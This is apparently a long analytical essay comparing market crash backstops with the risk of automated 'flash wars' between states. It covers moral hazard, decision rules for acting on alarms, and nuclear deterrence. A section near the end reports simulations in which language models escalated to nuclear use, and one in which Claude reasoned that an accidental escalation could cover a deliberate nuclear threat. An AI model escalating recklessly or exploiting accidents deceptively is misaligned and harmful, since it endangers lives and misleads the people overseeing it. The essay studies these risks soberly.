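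The theft left time to respond. Buterin (2016) explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the stolen ether had gone into an offshoot of the fund, and that the fund's own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks. Vitalik Buterin was one of Ethereum's founders, but he could not simply send the money back. Volunteers who called themselves Robin Hood tried to take it back from the thief and partly succeeded, according to Fortune (2016).

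The mildest official proposal was for miners to freeze the stolen ether by refusing any transaction involving it. Ethereum's developers asked users what they thought, and Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on how much debate it took to reach agreement. According to CriptoNoticias, the plan failed because a flaw in its code would have exposed the whole network to attack.

The remaining option was a "hard fork", a new version of the software that made one exception to the rules and moved the ether back. The foundation through which Ethereum's developers largely worked insisted that neither it nor any other single body could make the decision (Wilcke (2016), *To fork or not to fork*). In a poll weighted by ether holdings, 87 per cent of the votes cast were in favour, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. Many holders did not vote.

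The new version took effect on 20 July, with about 85 per cent of miners working on it. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the volunteers had secured, into an account from which investors could collect their money. Investors had already collected about 4.5 million when Buterin (2016) announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed*. The ether stolen from the fund was worth about $40 million by then, according to *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on the venture capitalist's blog AVC.

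A minority refused to switch and kept running the old ledger, on which the theft still stood, under the name Ethereum Classic. Its declaration calls a blockchain, the kind of ledger Ethereum uses, "absolute truth" and promises to keep it free of interference by third parties. This group saw little value in a ledger that the majority could rewrite even once. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, pointed out that anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both ledgers. He advised them to separate the two holdings, since someone could copy a payment made on one ledger and repeat it on the other.

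The split shows why reversing a theft without an authority needs nearly everyone to agree. Suppose a thief has taken 100 coins worth $10 each from Ana, and users then split between a new ledger, where Ana has the coins, and the old one, where the thief has them. If nearly everyone prefers the new ledger, its coins might be worth $9 and the old ones $1, so Ana recovers $900 and the thief keeps $100. If users divide evenly, each coin might be worth $5, and both end up with $500. Everyone else owns coins on both ledgers and still has $10 for every coin they started with, assuming the dispute hasn't reduced the coins' combined value.

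The value of what Ana gets back therefore depends on how many people accept the correction. A bare majority can't force those who reject it to treat the theft as void, because they can keep using the old ledger. The London Metal Exchange did not face this problem when it cancelled nickel trades in 2022, because Elliott could not run a second exchange on which its sales still counted.

Agreement was easier in 2016 because many users had a stake in undoing the theft, which hit a fund that held a seventh of all ether, and because the money did not move for weeks while they argued. But in the theft from Binance on 29 October 2026, hackers emptied wallets on ten separate blockchains, most of them in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether and Circle, which issue tokens worth a dollar each, froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes, because they can block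 any wallet that holds their tokens. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that could freeze them. Undoing the theft the way Ethereum's users did in 2016 would have meant persuading the users of several networks while the thieves were moving the money.

### Courts, rich owners and other differences

All of these markets had some help. After the 2026 theft, Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses, which it put at about $6.3 billion, from its protection fund and its own money. It also suspended withdrawals and began to reopen them three days after the theft. The loss was only about 4.4 per cent of what Binance held, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). Mt. Gox, an earlier exchange, lost most of its bitcoin to thieves and shut down.

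American prosecutors also obtained permission on 12 November to seize more than $1.2 billion linked to the theft, according to iProUP's *Cómo Binance convirtió el mayor hackeo cripto en una victoria* (2026). Six days later a court in Abu Dhabi ordered a worldwide freeze on up to $6.5 billion, backed by a constantly updated list of 26,000 wallet addresses, according to InfoCity's *Binance получила постановление суда ADGM для содействия возврату активов* (2026). A court order cannot move bitcoin by itself, but it gives an exchange a legal reason to hold stolen coins that arrive there. Traders who lost profits to auto-deleveraging in 2025 also threatened to sue, a threat that could have force only because the law applies to these markets.

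The state is even more involved in the currency market. Regulators supervise the big banks that trade in it, and a central bank can step in, as Switzerland's did in 2015. Banks had also learned from their losses on the franc, and some told the BIS that this was why they came through the sterling crash in good shape.

All of these losses were also in money, or in things with a market price, so a payment could largely make them good.

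The cases also differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the backstops affected any one result. Sterling crashed at an hour when few people trade it. Bank of England staff estimated that the same increase in price swings widened the gap between buying and selling prices about seven times as much at night as by day, although the estimate is very uncertain. The crypto traders of 2025 had borrowed heavily and were reacting to real news. Busier trading hours or smaller bets might have made more difference than an extra safeguard.

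US government bonds are a reason to doubt even the general pattern. Many consider their market the deepest bond market in the world, yet on 15 October 2014 prices swung violently during busy hours and returned almost to where they had been, without a halt in futures trading. Trading conditions took about a week to recover. After sterling crashed in the middle of the night, with its futures repeatedly halted, it was trading almost normally by the next day.

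## How the prospect of a rescue changes behaviour

Crashes are also hard to compare because traders know about backstops in advance. A firm that expects a guarantor to pay may borrow more, so a market with a guarantor may have larger losses to absorb. A firm that fears the exchange will cancel its trades may stop buying just when sellers need buyers.

### Other people's losses

Moral hazard means taking more risk because others will share the loss. Suppose a bank can make a safe loan that earns 4, or a risky one that earns 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 80. The risky loan earns 1 on average, so the bank makes the safe one. If the government would cover 60 of the 80, the bank's average profit on the risky loan rises to 7, and it switches. The public pays 6 on average, so the bank and the public together still earn only 1.

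*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) tests whether German banks took more risk between 1995 and 2006 when they expected a rescue. Governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. Dam and Koetter therefore used regional politics, which affected a bank's chance of a rescue but did not otherwise affect its risk. When expectations of a rescue rose by two standard deviations, a large change, the probability of official distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent.

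Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, studied American banks that applied for government capital during the 2008 crisis. The banks that received it then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. They mostly did so within categories that the rules treat as equally risky, so they looked safer by the official measures.

There is less evidence about clearinghouses, because so few have failed. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2020) uses archives to study the one that collapsed in Paris in 1974. One member had built up a very large position. The clearinghouse had reason to delay closing it, since a recovery in prices would have saved both the member and the clearinghouse, and others would bear much of any further loss. The delay increased the losses.

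Requiring a clearinghouse to risk its own money should reduce this temptation. In *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*, Huang and Takáts (2020) found that margins tended to prove too low less often at clearinghouses with more of their own capital at stake. Careful clearinghouses may also choose to risk more capital, so the result does not prove that having more at stake made them careful.

Guarantees have benefits that these studies do not measure. Depositors who expect the state to repay them have no reason to empty a sound bank during a panic. Moral hazard has to be weighed against that benefit, and regulators try to limit it with margin requirements, capital rules and inspections.

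### Rescues that drive buyers away

Buyers who cannot predict which trades an exchange will cancel have a reason to stay away.

Suppose a share worth $40 is falling, and a market maker buys 1,000 at $30 and resells them a minute later at $33, for a profit of $3,000. The exchange then decides to cancel every trade more than 20 per cent below $40. The purchase was 25 per cent below and is cancelled, but the sale was 17.5 per cent below and stands. The firm now owes 1,000 shares that it does not have. If the price has returned to $40, the firm loses $7,000 buying them. On these figures, the trade is worth making only if the chance of such a cancellation is below 30 per cent.

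A cut-off of 60 per cent would have let both trades stand, and one of 10 per cent would have cancelled both, so that the firm made neither a profit nor a loss. A firm that knew the cut-off beforehand could avoid the $7,000 loss, but it would have no reason to buy if the cut-off were 10 per cent.

The official findings on the May 2010 crash partly support this reasoning. Their executive summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints, lists the risk of cancelled trades as one of five things that firms weighed after their trading systems stopped. It concludes that uncertainty about cancellation "can affect" firms' willingness to offer liquidity.

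The fear of cancellation mainly helps to explain why some firms were slow to return to the market. It does less to explain why the market emptied, since many systems had stopped automatically before anyone considered whether trades might be cancelled. The staffs relied on interviews, and the summary does not give the number of firms for which cancellation was the deciding factor. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, welcomed the emphasis on "trade certainty". Its members would also profit from keeping what they bought cheaply.

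### When to act on an alarm

A state whose sensors report an attack has to decide whether to act before it knows if the report is true. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true. If it is true, waiting costs W. If it is false, acting costs L, but the state can undo a share r of that harm. On average, waiting costs pW and acting costs (1 − p)(1 − r)L, so the state should act if

pW > (1 − p)(1 − r)L.

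The table shows three cases. In each, the alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being true and a wrong action costs 100.

| Cost of waiting if the alarm is true (W) | Share of a wrong action the state can undo (r) | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 90 | Wait |
| 50 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.5 | Act |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 90 | Act |

In the first case the state should act only if the alarm is more than two-thirds likely to be true. If the state can undo 95 per cent of the harm, that threshold falls to one in eleven. The threshold is also one in eleven in the last case, where the state can undo nothing but believes that whoever strikes first will win the war. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason for caution only when waiting would not do too much harm.

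The rule's result depends on what a government counts as a loss. If a mistaken strike would start a war that costs 1,000 instead of 100, acting costs 900 on average in the last case, and the state should wait. Suppose instead that, in the first case, only 5 of the 100 falls on the state that acts and the rest on its neighbour. A government that counts only its own losses would compare 5 with 4.5 and act, although it could undo nothing.

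The government would then make the same choice as a state that can undo 95 per cent of the harm, but the neighbour would still suffer the harm. This is moral hazard between states. Retaliation makes the state that acted bear some of the harm, but it also increases the total harm.

The same arithmetic explains the worry that leaders might launch missiles more readily if they thought a device could destroy the missiles in flight. Being able to undo an action justifies acting on weaker evidence, but leaders may overestimate how much they can undo. If the state in the second case can really undo only 80 per cent of the harm, acting leads to an average loss of 18, more than three times the loss from waiting.

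### The value of waiting

The rule so far treats waiting as doing nothing, but a state that waits may also learn whether the alarm is true. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this kind of choice about developing wild land. If nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state, building on it permanently removes the option to preserve it. Preservation therefore has an extra value, even for a planner who does not mind risk.

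The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this quasi-option value in its guidance on weighing costs and benefits, and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The value exists only if there is uncertainty and an opportunity to learn more.

In the example where a state loses 1,000 if it never acts and the alarm is true, it might be able to find out whether the alarm is true by waiting ten minutes. If the attack is real, the state would then act late and lose 300. Its average loss is 30 if it waits ten minutes and then decides, 90 if it acts at once and 100 if it never acts. The information therefore reduces the average loss by 70 for a state that would otherwise hold its fire. But if the state could undo 95 per cent of a wrong action, its average loss from acting at once would be only 4.5, and it should not wait.

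Pakistan's restraint in 2022 fits this reasoning. Its officials could inspect the site where India's missile landed, and waiting did them little harm because no second missile followed.

Military crises fit the conditions less well than wild land does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive with time whatever the planner decided. In a crisis, a state may have to send an aircraft to get information, and the rival could mistake it for an attack. The rival may also supply false information, or use the ten minutes to strike again. The delay would not be worthwhile if it added more than 900 to the loss from a real attack, which is plausible if a state expects to lose its missiles on the ground.

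The idea also applies to business decisions, such as whether to build a factory now or wait for clearer demand. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how it relates to the theory of investment that Dixit and Pindyck set out in 1994. A firm may be better off postponing even a project it expects to be profitable, because the money is hard to recover once spent.

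### Nuclear restraint and its critics

Nuclear war is the extreme case of the rule, since nobody can undo any of the harm. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that this makes leaders careful. In earlier wars a government could misjudge how much it would lose in defeat. A government facing nuclear weapons doesn't need an exact calculation, because even a few warheads that got through would destroy more than it could hope to win. Waltz thought a gradual spread of the weapons would make war less likely.

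Robert Jervis, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), stressed that both sides are vulnerable. If each can retaliate after an attack, neither can protect itself by striking first, so leaders have good reason to avoid crises. In the rule, secure retaliation keeps W low because a state that waits can still hit back. His argument is weakest when a state doubts that its forces would survive an attack, which is also when it is most likely to act on a false alarm.

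In *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965), Glenn Snyder (not the Snyder of chain-ganging theory) suggested that this restraint has a drawback. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. It resembles moral hazard, because confidence that the worst will not happen encourages smaller risks. Snyder also recognised that fear of escalation might instead deter small wars.

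The Kargil war of 1999 gives both views some support. A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought to drive them back. The attack suggests that nuclear weapons did not deter a limited war, and that they may have made Pakistan bolder. But India kept its forces on its own side of the line, and the war stayed small.

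Statistical studies have not settled how nuclear weapons affect conflict between two states that both have them. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that such pairs were much less likely to go to war with each other. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) challenged that study's method and found no significant difference in wars or lower-level clashes. Few pairs of states have both had the weapons, so the results depend heavily on how researchers treat a handful of cases.

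Scott Sagan objected that leaders may never get the chance to be careful. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of how military organisations handled nuclear weapons, describes how a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder during the Cuban missile crisis and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

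Waltz replied that no such accident had ever led to nuclear war. Sagan thought this record owed something to luck, and that organisations tend to hide their mistakes instead of learning from them. He also argued, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that extra safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. Staff may leave the checking to one another, or managers may take greater risks because of the added protection.

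### Whether language models hold back

The dispute between Waltz and Sagan is about people, who may fear nuclear war in a way that an AI delegate does not. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had several older language models run invented countries in simulations. Most escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

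*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more detailed simulation with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of one of two nuclear-armed states, in six games against each of the other models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. The 30 possible moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the one that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side won if it gained enough territory. Nuclear-level moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen move with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was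 one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a large-scale nuclear attack. After 268 nuclear-level moves, the rival backed down only 25 per cent of the time. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing less extreme moves. Claude often threatened a large-scale nuclear attack but never carried one out.

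GPT-5.2 escalated much further, and won more often, in games that had to end by a certain turn. Payne scored moves from below zero for concessions to 1,000 for all-out war, and recorded the highest score each side reached. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in games without a deadline, and it won none of those against other models. In games with a deadline, its median was 900 and it won 75 per cent. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the change.

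The decision rule suggests a reason for this change. A losing model can wait if the game has no fixed end, but a deadline makes defeat final, so the model has more to lose by waiting. The game also rewarded escalation with territory, while the losses it listed were mainly military. A model that used nuclear weapons may have been reckless, or it may have worked out how to win a game in which civilian deaths did not count.

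The accidents are more worrying. They occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the models sometimes treated them as an advantage. In one case Claude reasoned that its rival would mistake an accidental escalation for deliberate strategy, which could provide cover for a real nuclear threat. Waiting helps less if a state prefers not to admit its mistake.

These results come from only 21 games. When GPT-5.2 played itself over a threatened ally, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, so constant escalation isn't inevitable.

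A much larger test gave less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of which concern a crisis or war. Eight models each answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, making up 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

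The figures of 95 per cent and 2 per cent are compatible because Payne counted whole games, in which two models had many turns to provoke each other, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers to single questions. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The comparison suggests that restraint in a single answer is weak evidence of restraint in a long contest.

The answers also varied for reasons that have little to do with the danger. All five runs of the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 per cent of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Across all models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that part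 of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a large nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The share did not rise significantly for the other five models. A rule-following adviser should respond when waiting becomes more harmful, but the added sentences both made waiting more harmful and suggested a nuclear strike, so it is unclear which the models responded to.

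*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested language models in a game, changing only the language of the prompt. Each model advised the only nuclear-armed state and, after nine fixed rounds of escalation, chose its action in the tenth. Launching would eliminate the opponent and end the game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English. Since the danger was the same in both languages, at least part of their caution depended on something other than the danger.

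Models may also handle risk differently from people in less dramatic choices. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports standard psychological tests of five models, four of which matched or beat people on every test. In choices between uncertain outcomes, the models consistently picked the option with the highest expected return but, unlike most people, hardly changed the size of their bets as the risk changed.

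There seems to be no published experiment that varies only whether an action can be undone. Payne's games and the benchmark varied the stakes, the deadline or the state, and the language study varied the prompt's wording.

A fairly simple experiment could give a model the same alarm many times, with a 10 per cent chance of being true and the costs of the first case, and vary how much of a wrong action the state could undo. A model that followed the rule would act only once that share reached about 94 per cent. Each question would need many repetitions because answers vary so much between identical runs. The experiment should also let the model ask for more information, which the benchmark did not allow. Otherwise it could not test whether a model recognises the value of waiting.

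## How far the market evidence transfers

Games between language models last a few dozen turns and involve invented countries. Trading programs have competed for years with real money, and writers on military technology have treated market crashes involving these programs as a warning for more than a decade.

### The flash-war comparison

Two Defense One essays from April 2015 use the 2010 crash to discuss autonomous weapons. The essay on killer robots contrasts Wall Street's trading programs, which interacted too fast for anyone to intervene, with Petrov's common sense in 1983. The other assumes that some autonomous weapons will always fail, however well engineers test them, and treats the exchanges' circuit breakers as a model for making such weapons fail safely.

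Paul Scharre gave the comparison its usual form in his 2018 Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second*. Regulators had managed the risk of flash crashes with circuit breakers, he wrote, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes". His book *Army of None*, also from 2018, adds the case of Knight Capital, according to a review by AI and Faith. Knight is a weaker parallel than the 2010 crash, because its program did something its owner never wanted and the fault lay inside one firm. Knight also had a backstop, since outside investors put in $400 million within days. The review is wrong to say that the losses left it bankrupt.

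*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) imagines several countries that have automated their defences, where one error could set off attacks and counterattacks too quickly for people to step in. It notes that the market soon recovered from the 2010 flash crash, whereas the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. It also calls the crash a financial catastrophe in which a trillion dollars vanished within minutes, but most of that value was back the same afternoon, so the crash is better evidence of how fast programs can move a market than of how much harm they do.

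*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the contrast, noting that market crashes "only affect money". That is fair for a crash lasting half an hour but not for a long financial crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a war between faithful delegates, in which governments write "red lines" into the instructions of millions of border drones. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone. The scenario shows how such a war could start, but not how likely one is.

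Behind most of these versions is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs that serve their owners loyally can do harm together.
2. In markets, most of that harm has stayed small or short.
3. Backstops did much of the work of containing it.
4. States have no equivalent backstops.
5. The calm of markets is therefore weak evidence that rival states could safely rely on similar programs.

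### Loyal programs in war

Markets support the first premise fairly well. In 2010, automatic stops that protected individual firms helped drain liquidity from the market. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, language-model traders crashed a share price by protecting their owners from a false report. The best objection is that wars may never involve enough capable machines to produce a similar effect.

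In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that AI needs plenty of data and clear judgments about what its users want. A ride-sharing company can automate billing and route-finding because it has records of many earlier trips and knows what a good route is. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and people on the same side often disagree about the war's aims. Commercial success may therefore be a poor guide to how AI performs in combat.

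In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas thought engineers could never test the programme's software under realistic conditions before the one war it had to fight. Programmers had corrected military software in the field in Vietnam, but they would have no such chance in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Lindsay concludes that we can probably discount simple scenarios of robot wars.

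Lindsay's argument is mainly about whether military AI will work well, but a flash war requires only that states use it. He expects defence contractors to oversell it, and each side's hopes for it to push the other to invest. A system that works poorly in unfamiliar conditions may also be more likely to mistake a transport aircraft for an attack. But Lindsay could reply that armies will notice the failures and keep people in charge. Language models have become much better at open-ended work since he wrote, although war still offers them little data to learn from.

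Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war too fast for human control might be several decades away. Today's nearest example is air and missile defence. Armed forces have been able to run it automatically since at least the 1980s but have seldom done so in conflict. Rodriguez, summarising the interview, contrasts physical war, which depends on moving supplies, with cyberattacks, which already happen at machine speed.

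A flash war is possible only where the speed of escalation depends on how fast decisions are made rather than how fast the weapons act. A missile takes minutes to arrive, so a state whose forces would survive it gains little by replying within a second. A cyberattack can do its damage in that second, so the market comparison is more useful for automated cyber defences than for long-range missiles.

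### What contained the damage in markets

The second premise is partly true by definition, since a collapse that never reversed would not count as a flash crash. But no crash that began among fast trading programs is known to have led to a long financial crisis. The 2008 crisis grew out of years of bad lending. The premise holds if it covers only that short record and if "contained" describes the market as a whole rather than the people who sold near the bottom.

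The optimists' best argument is against the third premise. Sterling recovered in 2016 even though nobody could halt trading across the whole market, so bargain hunters may deserve more credit than official backstops. One reply is that sterling traders still had supervised banks and enforceable contracts, but nobody has measured how much these helped.

A better reply is that states would lack the market's self-correction as well as its backstops. Someone who buys pounds cheaply during a crash profits from helping to end it, but nobody makes a similar profit by stepping between two missile batteries. The conclusion therefore holds even if bargain hunters, rather than backstops, rescued the market.

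The cost of war does discourage states from fighting. Lindsay's 2024 paper explains this with a standard bargaining model. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight. If automation cuts the cost to 2 each, that range narrows to between 58 and 62.

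Lower war costs also make misjudgment more dangerous. Suppose A overestimates its chance of winning at 80 per cent while B still puts it at 60. If war costs each side 10, A will demand at least 70 and B will concede at most 70, so a deal is barely possible. If war costs each side 2, A demands at least 78 and B concedes at most 62, so no deal is possible. Lindsay adds that AI could also make war more destructive, which would widen the range of possible deals, so it is unclear whether AI would strengthen or weaken the brake. The brake also depends on governments comparing costs, which they may not have time to do in the first minutes of an automated exchange.

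*Preventing a flash war*, by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, offers a more hopeful reading that credits regulation instead of bargain hunters. It argues that the controls adopted after 2010 strengthened American markets by reassuring investors. It suggests that similar controls might make commanders willing to trust military AI, and that the Pentagon should simulate escalation to test the controls. American exchanges learned from the crash and filed their plan for price bands within a year, but they could do this because they had survived it and could study millions of recorded trades. Simulation is the obvious substitute for the experience of a real war, but Parnas's doubt about testing applies to it as well.

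### What states have instead

States have some backstops of their own. Lindsay writes that "Anarchy is not absolute", and that even the world wars involved some coordination between enemies. Hotlines and reparations are further examples, but each requires a hostile government to agree or be defeated, and neither would stop an exchange that lasts ten minutes.

A stronger objection comes from Michael Horowitz, who with Scharre proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous systems. He argues that states may not need such backstops if they refuse to let machines make the decisive choices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he points out that armed forces want their weapons to work and that leaders dislike losing control of them. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear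 decisions. AI could also detect a launch sooner and leave more time to think.

Horowitz expects the outcome to depend mostly on whether a state trusts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state confident in that ability has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. But AI could undermine that confidence, for example if drones could continuously track a rival's mobile missile launchers. Horowitz thinks this would be hard, because the launchers would move again before a strike could reach them. He also expects states to avoid putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, but concedes that Russia, which has described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that carries them, is a large exception.

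Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) had already noted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the speed of autonomous systems might give leaders more time, but might also lead a state that feared losing a fast conventional war to turn to nuclear weapons earlier. Horowitz's later article adds that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, which makes them less likely to catch its errors, and too little later.

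All these reasons to expect fewer accidents deserve weight, but they don't address the fourth premise, which is about what would limit the damage after an accident.

The market evidence supports only a modest conclusion, which is easy to overstate. *Preventing a flash war* argues that if programs crashed a tightly regulated market, a flash war could erupt even faster on an unpredictable battlefield. The crash alone doesn't show this, because regulated markets handle enormous numbers of orders every day, which gives errors far more chances to happen, and some regulations, such as trading halts that apply in only part of a market, may themselves add to disorder. Horowitz thinks there isn't enough evidence yet to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Having only weak evidence of safety doesn't tell us how great the danger is.

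### Four factors

The lasting harm to expect each year is the number of incidents in a year multiplied by the chance that one spreads, the loss if it does, and the share of that loss that nobody can recover. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Factor | Markets | States | What market data can tell us about states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 10 | 0.1 | Very little, since armed forces meet far less often than traders do |
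| Chance that an incident spreads | 0.1 | 0.5 | Some of what makes spreading more likely, but not the probability |
| Loss if it spreads | 100 | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Share nobody can recover | 0.05 | 1 | Only that losses are easier to repair when the thing lost has a price |
| Lasting harm per year | 5 | 500 | |

The states in this example have one incident for every hundred in the markets, but their expected harm is a hundred times larger. Each incident is five times as likely to spread and does a hundred times as much damage if it spreads, and nobody can repair any of that damage. If states were careful enough that only one incident in 200 spread, their expected harm would be the same as the markets'.

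Much of the published disagreement arises because writers address different factors. Horowitz gives reasons to expect few incidents and little spreading, while Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise how large the loss could be and how little of it anyone could repair, so both could be right. Market data are mostly useful for judging how incidents spread, and even there the mechanisms differ. A market can empty because many firms do the same thing at once, whereas two hostile states respond to each other in turn. Trading programs that buy and resell among themselves within seconds, as some did in 2010, are a closer match to exchanges between states.

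The market column also describes markets that already have backstops. Suppose that without them an incident would spread 40 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, and that a quarter of the loss would be permanent. Expected harm would rise to 10 × 0.4 × 100 × 0.25 = 100. If firms took more care because they expected no rescue, and had four incidents a year instead of 10, expected harm would be 40. Nobody knows the true figures, and we cannot work them out from the crypto and sterling crashes.

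No flash war between states has happened since automated air defences appeared in the 1980s, but this record is weak evidence. With the invented numbers, an incident between states spreads 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty years on average. If that rate is constant, the chance of forty years without such a spread is e^(−0.05 × 40), or about 14 per cent. Forty quiet years are mildly reassuring, but they could be luck. They also include little real testing, because forces have rarely used the automatic modes in conflict. When American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the victims' governments were allies and had no reason to retaliate.

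A long quiet record can also hide rare extremes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions outnumbered escalation in the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, though nuclear strikes did occur in rare cases. The paper adds that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that escalate catastrophically. Expected harm between states depends heavily on those rare choices, and average behavior reveals little about them.

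### When findings carry over

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers the objection that analysts have no historical data on autonomous weapons and may mistake projections for data. He answers that American defence planners have long relied on evidence-based prediction. That is a fair defence of making predictions, but planners still have to decide which evidence from other settings applies.

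Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave a formal answer in *External Validity* (2014). They use a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people's ages differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug gives young patients 2 extra months of health and old patients 10. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are young, the average gain there is 4.4 months. If only 40 per cent are young in New York, the average gain there is 6.8. In symbols,

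P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The "do" means that researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who takes it. The star marks the new city. The formula works only if the drug has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities.

For trading programs and states, x is the use of fast automated systems, y is the harm, and z is whether backstops exist. Stock market data come almost entirely from cases with backstops, but a forecast for states needs data from cases without them, so more market data of the same kind would not help. The Los Angeles trial would have had the same problem if it had enrolled no old patients.

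Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams of causes and mark each point where two settings might work differently. For markets and states, one of those points is the harm itself, because a falling price and a missile do damage in different ways. Adjusting for backstops cannot remove that difference. Some findings may still carry over, such as the finding that programs reacting to one another can act before their owners understand what is happening.

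*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, compares two nutrition programmes that advised mothers on feeding their children. The one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu reduced malnutrition, while a similar one in Bangladesh had little effect. One reason Cartwright and Hardie give is that the advice helped only where mothers controlled the food, and in rural Bangladesh men usually bought it and mothers-in-law often shared it out. They call conditions like mothers' control of the food "support factors".

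A trading halt has support factors too. Everyone must obey it, and there must be buyers who might come back. The five-second stop in Chicago seems to have had both, while the halt in Seoul in October 2026 was obeyed, but few buyers returned. A pause between armies would need other support, such as sensors that both sides trust and defences that keep running. The market evidence shows that a pause can work somewhere, but not that those conditions hold at a border. The same approach also gives optimists an argument, because different conditions can sometimes have the same effect. For example, two states that could each survive a first strike have a reason to wait, even though no exchange can force them to.

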